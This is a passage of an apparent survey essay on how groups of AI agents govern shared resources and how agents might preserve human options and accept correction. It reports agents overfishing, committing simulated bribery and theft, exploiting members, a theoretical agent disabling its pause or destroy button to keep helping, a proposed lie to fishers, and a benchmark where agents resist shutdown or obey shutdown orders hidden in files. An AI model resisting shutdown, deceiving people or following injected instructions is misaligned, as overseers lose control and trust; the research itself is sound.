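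Most of the 15 models never kept the resource alive for all twelve months, and they often destroyed it in the first. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Letting the agents talk cut overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

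Later models do better on average, but their results vary widely. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a version of the lake in which every agent needs 7 tons a round or starves. Without any laws, GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 destroyed the lake after an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, yet more than three of its five agents starved on average, presumably because they caught too little. A model that can protect a resource therefore may not be able to look after the group that depends on it. We can't rely on smarter models to fix this, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation.

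### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to the lake in a simulation called AgentElect. In the standard version, four of the eight agents are candidates, each with an assigned attitude to others. An altruistic candidate puts the group first even when that leaves it worse off, a prosocial one wants the group to do well, an individualistic one pursues its own interests, and a competitive one also wants the others to do badly. The simulation runs for up to six cycles. In each one, the candidates publish policies for the lake, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads.

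The elected leader has little formal power, because every agent reads the winning policy but still chooses its own catch in private. The leader sees the true catches and reports them to the group, and in half the runs the prompts allowed false public statements. The leader therefore governs mainly by persuasion, much like the influential agents in groups with no hierarchy.

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. They caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and lasted 35.5% longer. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents with honest prompts.

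| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that lasted all 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected, average of three candidate pools | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, average of four types | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elected leaders by a wide margin. The average for fixed leaders is lower than for elected ones mostly because it includes the competitive leader, whose groups nearly always emptied the lake at once. Without that leader, the average fixed leader's group caught about 189 and lasted 4.7 cycles, slightly better than the elected leaders' groups. Elections seem to have helped by protecting groups from a terrible leader rather than by finding the best one. This is still useful when nobody knows the candidates' real attitudes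 in advance. Voters did distinguish between candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

Electing a leader can fail to protect the group when most of the candidates are selfish and free to deceive. With one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate, and prompts that allowed deception, only one GPT-4o group in ten lasted all six cycles. With the same mix of candidates but honest prompts, every group of 20 GPT-4.1 agents survived. Without a leader, GPT-4.1 groups of that size emptied the lake in the first cycle every time.

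The comparison with leaderless groups is flawed because those groups contained no agents with assigned attitudes. An altruistic candidate that loses still fishes lightly and can still argue for restraint. Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates in how often others referred to them or invited them to speak. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates would show how much voting contributes.

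### Laws that agents write and run

Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, lets the agents make their own laws. After each round of fishing, they discuss rules and may propose laws as short computer programs. A sandbox tests each law on a copy of the simulated world and returns invalid ones for repair. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. Laws can cap catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group.

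Eight models each played five runs per condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and no agent starved, even if the group removed some agents by law.

| Lake, once its capacity settles | Sustainable catch | Catch five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

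Self-government raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained most, going from no successes to four in five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three in five to one in five. The evidence suggests an overall benefit but is not conclusive. If self-government had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 30 times, or about once in five after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

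The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Under fatal scarcity, groups with laws succeeded in only one run in 40. The lake could still support four agents, which need 28 tons between them, so a group that removed one member while the lake was full could have kept the rest alive. Agents thought of this and proposed many exile laws, but voted them down.

Many of the laws were also harsher than this arithmetic required. Of the 118 exile laws that named specific agents under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Groups that had already overfished may have needed to remove that many, but agents had an obvious reason to vote against their own exile, and those named voted yes only 6% of the time.

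It's debatable whether refusing to exile a colleague counts as a failure. Many people would prefer agents that wouldn't sacrifice one another, even if the group did worse. But the agents' refusals depended heavily on how the choice was presented. Rehm took one law from a run and showed voters several versions of it. They approved the removal 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim, and 54.7% when the removal would come later and the list of effects didn't mention it. Two-thirds of those who saw the delayed version described the removal in their own explanations, so most of them knew about it.

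Adding a single sentence also changed how agents voted. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when the sentence reminded them of their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it prompted them to follow their own interest. More than 90% of ballots recorded an ethical concern whichever sentence was added, so voicing a concern didn't predict how an agent would vote. Whoever writes the ballot in such a system has the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux worry about, even if every agent has an equal vote.

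Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. One change let a single agent enact laws without a vote. This raised success to 15%, but every exile law then went into force. Qwen 3.5 122B accounted for four of the six successes. Another change let the agents reason at length, which raised success to 27.5%, and the groups that succeeded always did so by removing members.

Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units also raised success to 27.5%, but in ten of these eleven successes the group kept all five agents. A full lake provides 7 tons less than the group needs each round, a shortfall of at most 84 tons over the game, so the reserve could have covered everyone. Most groups still failed to pass laws that distributed the reserve well enough, and all the successes came from three of the eight models. But the reserve removed much of the need to sacrifice agents, which better voting rules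 couldn't do.

### Competing centres that members can leave

A dominated member might not need a vote if it could join another group. This is the idea behind polycentric governance, a term Ostrom and others used for systems with several largely independent centres of authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) worked out when the threat of members leaving keeps a leader honest, and then tested AI agents.

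In the model, an agent working alone loses 1 each round. A group of any size shares the same loss of 1, so each of its *m* members loses 1/*m*. Members who hand their decisions to the group's centre each lose a further 0.6 for giving up control. Such a member loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in a pair, which is worse than working alone, but only about 0.93 in a group of three. The smallest worthwhile group therefore has three members.

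The centre can take 0.4 a round from any member. Members can leave only every five rounds, and after each round the game has a 99% chance of continuing. Taking from one member for five rounds gains the centre about 1.96, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. If that member then leaves a group of seven for good, the centre's share of the cost rises from 1/7 to 1/6. The increase adds up to about 2.26 over the rest of the game, so the centre loses more than it gained. In a group of eight, the share rises only from 1/8 to 1/7, for a total loss of about 1.70, so the centre still comes out ahead.

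Groups can hold a self-interested central government to account only if they have three to seven members. Thirty agents would need five to ten such groups for everyone to belong to one. A single government over all thirty would save its members the most money, but it would have almost no reason to care about losing any one of them.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Five simulations began with one centre in charge of everyone and five with all agents independent. Two or more groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 five-round periods. But the groups kept changing. Many agents joined larger groups to share costs, then left after the centre exploited them. Some of these groups reached 14 members.

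Competition between centres didn't protect members well. In the runs that began with a single centre, centres exploited members in 52.9% of member-rounds after the opening period, and they captured 104.4% of the gains from working together, so ordinary members would have been better off alone. In the runs that began with independent agents, the figures were 42.2% and 91.9%.

Exploited members had to leave at the next opportunity, so weak enforcement can't explain this result. The main difference between the theory and the simulation is that the theory assumes a lost member is gone for good, while in the simulation new members could arrive and former ones could become eligible to return. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than Luna, seems to have understood this better. In the same situations, Sol began new exploitation 41.8% of the time and Luna 31.8%. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations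 emphasized that replacements would come, while Luna's emphasized the lasting harm of losing members.

Greater skill made Sol a worse leader because Sol saw that the penalty was weak. Sol judged only situations that Luna's groups had created, so nobody knows how a society of Sol agents would develop. Members of such a society might be quicker to see which centres to avoid. Lasting reputations would help them, since the agents couldn't see how a centre had treated others.

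### Separated powers

Ruan and Zhang propose AgentCity, a system that divides authority by function among agents with different owners, who can't rely on one company to run everything. Agents make laws, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. The laws are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no participant controls. Anyone can read the contract an agent voted for, even though the agent's reasoning may be opaque.

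Three levels of contract limit what the agents can change. People write the basic rules and the procedures, and agents write only the contracts for particular tasks. Every agent can be traced to a human owner who puts down a deposit. If the agent cheats, a human panel can freeze it and take money from the owner. Ruan and Zhang argue that if every agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the group will come to act as people want.

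So far, the system is almost entirely a design. Ruan and Zhang ran pilots with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the game produced a dilemma and that different sets of rules gave measurably different results. The main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress when they published, and they planned another with up to 1,000. These experiments use a program in place of the human judges. They also assume that four official "clerk" agents are honest, including the one that turns approved proposals into contracts. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the system has no defence left if most agents are hostile and the judges are compromised.

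The restaurant bookings are a problem for the central argument. Both assistants already served their owners faithfully, and only a new rule, the cancellation fee, gave them a reason to hold back. The benefit would therefore have to come from the laws the agents pass, not from accountability to owners alone.

Formally separating powers may do little by itself to prevent corruption. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), agents held government offices under three institutional templates. The "communist" template concentrated executive power, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts. These names only label the simulations, and the results don't measure real countries. Another AI model searched the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, theft or favouritism, and the table gives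 the percentage of runs in which it found at least one clear case.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The federal template did worse than the socialist one for four of the six models. Most of these gaps could be chance, as each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs, but Claude's rise from no corrupt runs to six in ten is harder to explain that way. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separated powers, because the socialist template also had a constitutional court, and the federal one had 28 agents rather than 23, which gave the judge more chances to find a single corrupt act.

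S P and Kumaraguru's own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that, except where corruption is near its maximum, the structure of government matters more than the model. Even without Qwen 3.5 4B, which was corrupt in every run, corruption under the socialist template alone ranged from 0% for Claude to 80% for two other Qwen models. Changing the template made a smaller difference than this for every model. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that a model's good behaviour under one structure doesn't guarantee it under another.

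### Rules that instruct and rules that enforce

The agents in the corruption study learned their powers and limits from text. A "game master", also a language model, decided the results of their actions. One safeguard was a charter in the agents' memory that banned bribes and collusion. S P and Kumaraguru report that light safeguards like this reduced the risk in some settings but didn't consistently prevent severe failures. They call for enforceable rules and human oversight of important actions.

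An instruction can help agents that are already willing to cooperate a lot, even if nobody enforces it. AgentElect's winning policies were not binding, but they helped groups agree on how much to catch. The effect depends on which agents get the instruction, however. Emergence World's towns all had the same unenforced constitution, and some followed it far better than others.

Penalties help with agents that are less willing to cooperate. Ruan and Zhang cite a study that repeated Ostrom's laboratory experiments using language models. Agents reached full efficiency when they had both agreements and penalties but failed when they could only talk. It also matters whether agents can opt out of penalties. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with penalties and cooperated,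 while agents trained to reason joined the group without penalties and exploited it. A voluntary system of penalties may therefore mostly attract the agents that least need penalties.

A rule can be enforced exactly and still not help. GovSim-SelfGovern carried out its laws exactly, but Mistral Small 4's groups did worse with laws than without them. Enforcers can also misuse their power. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competitive groups in which agents can report one another. Its simplest mechanism removes any agent that another reports and cuts off its future rewards. When one agent's loss is another's gain, this rule would reward false accusations, so the paper also explores more robust versions.

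Somebody also has to run the software that enforces the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) asks what happens when Emergence World's engine enforces them, and points out that one party runs both that engine and every agent in the town. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent share no such authority. Ruan and Zhang hope a public blockchain could take its place, but a contract on the blockchain can control only what passes through it. It could withhold payment for a task, but it couldn't stop two agents from making a private deal elsewhere.

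### Whether order among agents serves people

None of these simulated groups included a person. Five agents that each take 10 tons of fish a month score perfectly in GovSim. If a village also depended on the lake, the agents would be taking the entire sustainable catch, and any fishing by the villagers would deplete the lake. The agents' survival rate and equality score would not reflect this problem.

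When agents in a market cooperate, customers can be harmed. The pricing programs at German petrol stations apparently avoided competing on price, so drivers paid more. *Institutional AI* (2026) therefore designs its institutions to break up cooperation among sellers. It compares agents under no rules, agents whose prompts forbid collusion, and agents that software monitors and penalises. A group's institutions need a purpose set from outside the group, because the sellers would willingly vote for higher prices.

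Ostrom's principles need similar care when applied to AI agents. She wanted outside authorities to respect a community's right to organise, since fishers usually know their waters better than a distant ministry does and have to live with the results. Ruan and Zhang translate this as a rule that outsiders can't override the contracts agents deploy, which could shield software from human control. AgentCity limits this danger by reserving its basic rules for people and letting a human panel freeze operations, so the agents govern themselves within permissions set by people.

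Those safeguards give power mainly to the people who fund the system, own its agents or sit on its panel. If landlords' agents agreed on rents with each other, the tenants might be able to read the contract on the public ledger, but would have no vote on it. Landlords who were satisfied with the contract would have no reason to punish their agents. The tenants would need a right to challenge the contract, and a judge who didn't answer to the landlords.

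## Building agents to increase people's options

Besides having a judge protect tenants from landlords' agents, developers could make people's power one of the agents' own goals. Several research groups have proposed agents that try to maximize the number of different outcomes people can bring about. Such an agent wouldn't need to know what anyone wants, much as a locksmith can open a door without knowing where the customer is going.

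### Measuring options in bits

These proposals build on empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes someone can bring about by their own actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *Empowerment* (2005) for any animal, person or robot that acts and senses. They wanted a general reason to prefer some situations to others, and noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person.

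They treat actions as a message that someone sends into the world and later reads back through their senses. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information about the actions that could show up in what the person senses afterwards:

empowerment = maximum over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*)

I(*A*; *S*) = sum over all *a* and *s* of p(*a*) × p(*s*|*a*) × log₂[p(*s*|*a*) / p(*s*)]

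*A* stands for the person's next few actions and *a* for one particular sequence of them. *S* stands for what the person senses afterward and *s* for one particular result. The probability of choosing *a* is p(*a*), the probability of sensing *s* after doing *a* is p(*s*|*a*), and the overall probability of *s* is p(*s*). I(*A*; *S*), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the result reveals about the actions. The maximum is the largest value of I(*A*; *S*) across every possible mix of actions, as if the person had free will and could choose any of them.

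In a predictable world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Suppose someone faces four open doors to four different rooms. If they choose each door a quarter of the time, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1 / (1/4) = 4, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, the person has 0 bits. Unreliable actions count for less. Two switches that always light different lamps give 1 bit, but if each lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, they give about 0.53 bits.

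Klyubin and colleagues count an outcome as under a person's control only if the person can perceive it. A neurosurgeon might know that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this doesn't count as control if the patient can't detect the firing. The restriction is awkward when an AI agent works out of its user's sight, because the user may influence results they never see.

An agent that maximised its own empowerment would be a power-seeker. The proposals apply the measure to people instead.

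### An assistant that leaves the choices to the person

Programming assistants suggest code as a person types. They often begin well and then run on into decisions the programmer wanted to make. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe a training method called Empower that teaches an assistant to stop before such decisions:

1. The method takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point.
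2. A language model reads the part before the cut and calculates how probable the actual continuation is, one token at a time.
3. The method keeps the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

For example, suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of about 84%, and all four about 34%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

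Predictable text reveals little about the direction a program will take, so the programmer loses little by not typing it and gets to the next real choice sooner. But unpredictability sets only an upper limit on how much a choice matters. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess but usually has no effect on what the program does.

Predictable steps can also be important. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act automatically when a person would predictably have taken the same action. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, so their approval was very predictable. An agent trained this way might learn to approve dangerous commands along with safe ones.

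Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on 4,138 programming-contest problems, using solutions written by another AI model. They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a more conventional training method.

They also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B, but one was trained with Empower, while the other lacked that training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

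| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. Empower gave participants only about a third as much text to read as the untrained assistant did. They each accepted roughly 17 of Empower's suggestions, compared with 21 of the untrained assistant's, so much of Empower's appeal may have come from interrupting less. An untrained assistant that interrupted as little might have done nearly as well. In the simulations, though, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens sometimes had similar acceptance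 rates and still led to fewer correct programs, so brevity probably isn't the whole explanation.

The participants' preference is only weak evidence that Empower increased their control, because Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that expands its user's options may reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with that assistant than with a reference assistant, which acted at random in their experiments.

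They use a variant called effective empowerment, which is easier to compute because it considers how a person actually behaves instead of the best possible mix of actions. Oddly, under this variant a person who always takes the first of four open doors has zero empowerment, although the original definition would give them 2 bits.

Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's current goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which each type disempowered the bystander.

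| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The paper counts any loss of empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so a rate near 50% could mean that bystanders were about as likely to gain as to lose. The rate also depends on the baseline, which is a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant never moved the box. A random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, so doing nothing counted as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

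The 96% figure is harder to dismiss. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. They suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to reach. The option-maximising assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would wander at random, so it had less reason to interfere. Maximising options did better than inferring goals in this test, but the advantage may depend on that assumption.

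Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But it helped the user significantly less, so people buying an assistant for themselves might prefer the original.

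### Dividing options fairly

A plain sum of bits also does not account for inequality. If one person has 16 options and another has only 1, they have 4 bits and 0 bits, for a total of 4. If each has 4 options instead, they have 2 bits each, and the total is again 4. An agent that maximises the sum therefore has no reason to prefer the equal split. Adding up the options themselves would be worse, because the unequal split has 17 options and the equal one has 8.

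Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that does prefer the equal split. It has four steps:

1. For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates *C*, the probability that the person will reach it, reduced for any delay.
2. It combines the goals into that person's power, *I* = log₂(sum over goals of *C*^ζ). The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options.
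3. It combines the people into *P* = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*)). A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.
4. It combines present and future into *L* = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (sum over times of γ^*k* × 2^(−η*P*))^ρ. Here *k* is the number of steps into the future. The discount rate γ gives less weight to later times, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty.

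Suppose ζ is 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Under Klyubin and colleagues' measure, both people would have 1 bit, since each can choose between two distinguishable actions.

In the example with two people, if ξ is 1, the unequal split scores −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09, and the equal split scores −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. The person with a single option adds 1 to the sum, so *P* stays below zero however many options the other person gets. Similarly, if η is 1 and the agent values both periods equally, two periods with 1 bit each are better than one period with 2 bits and one with none.

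The agent chooses actions with a higher *L* more often, but doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham want this because any formula will probably miss something important about power, and always maximizing the formula could do serious harm.

### How much the formula protects one person

An earlier version, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), set ξ to 1 so that an agent could not justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving more options to someone else. The 2026 paper derives its formulas from explicit requirements and shows the limit of this protection. If everyone starts with two options, no gain to *k* other people can make up for one person's loss of choice as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is only one other person when ξ is 1.

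The protection can fail with as few as three people. If each has two options, *P* is −log₂(1.5), or about −0.58. If the agent takes away one person's choice and gives the other two eight options each, *P* rises to −log₂(1.25), or about −0.32, so the agent would count this as an improvement. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

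The others have less to gain if they start out with more options. If they have 1,024 each and ξ is 1, more than 500 of them would have to benefit before the agent could justify removing one person's last choice. The formula therefore protects people best where most others already have many options.

### What the agent would do when someone tries to stop it

Heitzig and Potham use small mathematical models to work out several kinds of agent behaviour. For example, the agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. If people choose the wrong action 10% of the time and each step of delay makes a goal 1% less valuable, asking once raises the discounted chance of getting the right result from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would outweigh the reduction in mistakes.

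The agent would also make binding promises about how it would respond to people's actions. For example, it could label a button and always do what the label says when someone presses it. People can plan better when they know what the agent will do, so they can reach more of their goals.

An agent built to increase people's options may still disable the controls they could use to stop it. In one model, the agent has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently end its help to people. A working pause button gives people an extra choice, and pausing interrupts that help only for a while, so the agent leaves this button working unless people depend heavily on the agent or seem too likely to press either button.

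Heitzig and Potham simulated an agent whose help is worth 10 bits and found that it would leave the pause button on if it expected people to use it less than about once in every 11 opportunities. However, the appendix uses *y*^(−ξη) for a person with power *y*, whereas the paper's objective requires 2^(−ξη*y*). If ξ and η are both 1, the correct formula lowers the threshold to about once in every 1,000 opportunities. Each extra bit of help roughly halves the threshold, so a more useful agent would be less willing to let people pause it.

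This is the familiar argument for self-preservation, except that the agent wants to survive so that it can help people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the agent would refuse only when refusing increased human power. But the agent might calculate human power incorrectly, and people would then need to be able to stop it.

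Such an agent could dominate people on Pettit's definition even while giving them more options than they had before. The formula estimates what people can achieve given how the agent will actually behave, so an agent that has the power to take away people's options but will never use it gets the same score as an agent without that power.

Binding promises could help, if someone other than the agent can enforce them. The 2025 version encouraged such promises by having the agent assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the agent plan for a small chance that it will break down or start working against people. This would discourage the agent from making people depend on it, and might give it a reason to leave them a way to stop it.

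They also make other predictions without formal analysis. The agent would usually divide resources equally and follow social norms. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by doing research that only it could understand. In some social dilemmas it might deceive people about one another, perhaps by telling each fisher on a shared lake that all the others had promised to hold back. The lie could preserve the fish and leave everyone with more options, but only until someone found out.

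Very little of this has experimental support. In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because there was only one person, the experiment couldn't test whether the robot would share power fairly. It also had no pause button. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

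### When more options are not better

Long menus can make it harder for people to choose well. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by assuming that people make more mistakes as the number of options grows. In their model, the best menu has about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) options, where β represents how reliably a person picks the option they want. If the other parameter, ζ, is 2, a person with a β of 2 should get about six options, and a person with a β of 1 about two.

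The agent has to estimate β and could get it wrong. If it underestimates someone's judgement, it may offer two options when six would have been better, and the person might never learn about the other four. That is a form of agenda control, even though the agent is trying to empower the person. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in an agent's model of people could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power those people have.

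People also give up options on purpose. A gambler who asks a casino to bar them has fewer options afterwards and may be much better off. Heitzig and Potham's agent might refuse to let someone harm themselves if it predicted that they would, but it would be acting on its prediction, not on the person's request. *Who's in Charge?* handles the case better, because it ties empowerment to acting on one's own values, which people have to discover for themselves.

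The number of options also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes between them. Someone choosing among 16 shades of white paint has 4 bits, while a patient deciding whether to have an operation has 1. Heitzig and Potham recognise that goals with many minor variations could distort their measure. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues against reducing people's agency to any single score. It recommends separate measures, such as whether users keep control of consequential actions and whether the agent supports their relationships with other people instead of replacing them. Several measures would capture more of people's agency, but engineers would still have to decide what the agent should do when the measures conflicted.

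### Working out what people want

Many of these problems would be smaller if the agent knew what people wanted. In an assistance game, the agent doesn't know the person's goal at first and tries to infer it from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant this way for a construction game. The assistant built about 26% of each structure, and the simulated person needed fewer actions than with assistants trained by two conventional methods.

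An agent that knows the goal can do more of the work. Someone who wants to build a tower would be better off with a helper that lays bricks than with one that keeps every possible design open. But the helper has to guess the goal correctly and in time. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches a person assemble two coloured blocks. If it waits too long to infer which two, it can't help much, but if it decides too early, it may pick the wrong ones and have to change course later.

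Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the two approaches. An agent could start by treating all goals as equally likely, then give more weight to some as it learned about the person. If it learned quickly, it would act much like an ordinary assistant, and if it learned slowly or forgot what it had learned, it would keep more options open in case the person changed their mind. This could work well for everyday tasks, but it wouldn't stop the agent from resisting a pause if it was sure it knew what the person wanted.

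### Training agents to accept correction

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, changed instructions and shutdown. Heitzig and Potham hope it will follow from an agent's wish to empower people. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would instead make it the agent's only goal. Their agent would try to keep its principal able to understand, change and stop it. It would value its own survival only as a way to serve the principal, and would shut down as soon as the principal asked.

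Their examples show how cautious such an agent would be. If it finds the refrigerator open, it closes the door, because the door can easily be reopened but spoiled food can't be saved. It then tells the principal, in case the door was open for a reason. If the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it must not donate the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, because that would put its own idea of a good result ahead of the instruction.

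Potham and Harms think corrigibility might reinforce itself, since an agent that was roughly corrigible would want its principal to fix any remaining flaws. They propose several ways to train for it and suggest testing them on models of different sizes, but report no results. According to Wilbin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work had followed.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) keeps the agent's ordinary goal but changes how the agent is rewarded. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also prevent any changes to its goal without losing reward, and at each step it chooses the action with the highest prediction. The prediction already includes whatever the agent could gain by resisting changes, so actually resisting gains it nothing more. Hudson found that this led to corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and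 in language models prompted with the idea. The method is more developed than Potham and Harms's proposal, but neither the grid-world tests nor the prompting tests are close to training a capable agent.

Current agents usually stop when told to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents' work and ran 63,000 tests of how seven models responded. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of coding tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives results for the second set of tasks. In a separate test, the researchers hid 32 unauthorised shutdown requests in files and other data that the agents read.

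| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check available | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

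An agent that stops readily for its operator is often easy for an attacker to stop too, unless it can check who is asking. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden request, but it also failed to comply with nearly a quarter of the genuine ones until it could verify them. Adding a signature check made most models much more obedient, which suggests that some of their apparent resistance was doubt about who was in charge.

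Doubt about the request doesn't explain every failure. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Some failures were milder than they appear, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

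Even perfect corrigibility would protect only the principal. Potham and Harms say an agent that refuses an order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust has failed to be corrigible. But they also want technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands, so the principal's ability to correct the agent would no longer be the only thing that mattered.

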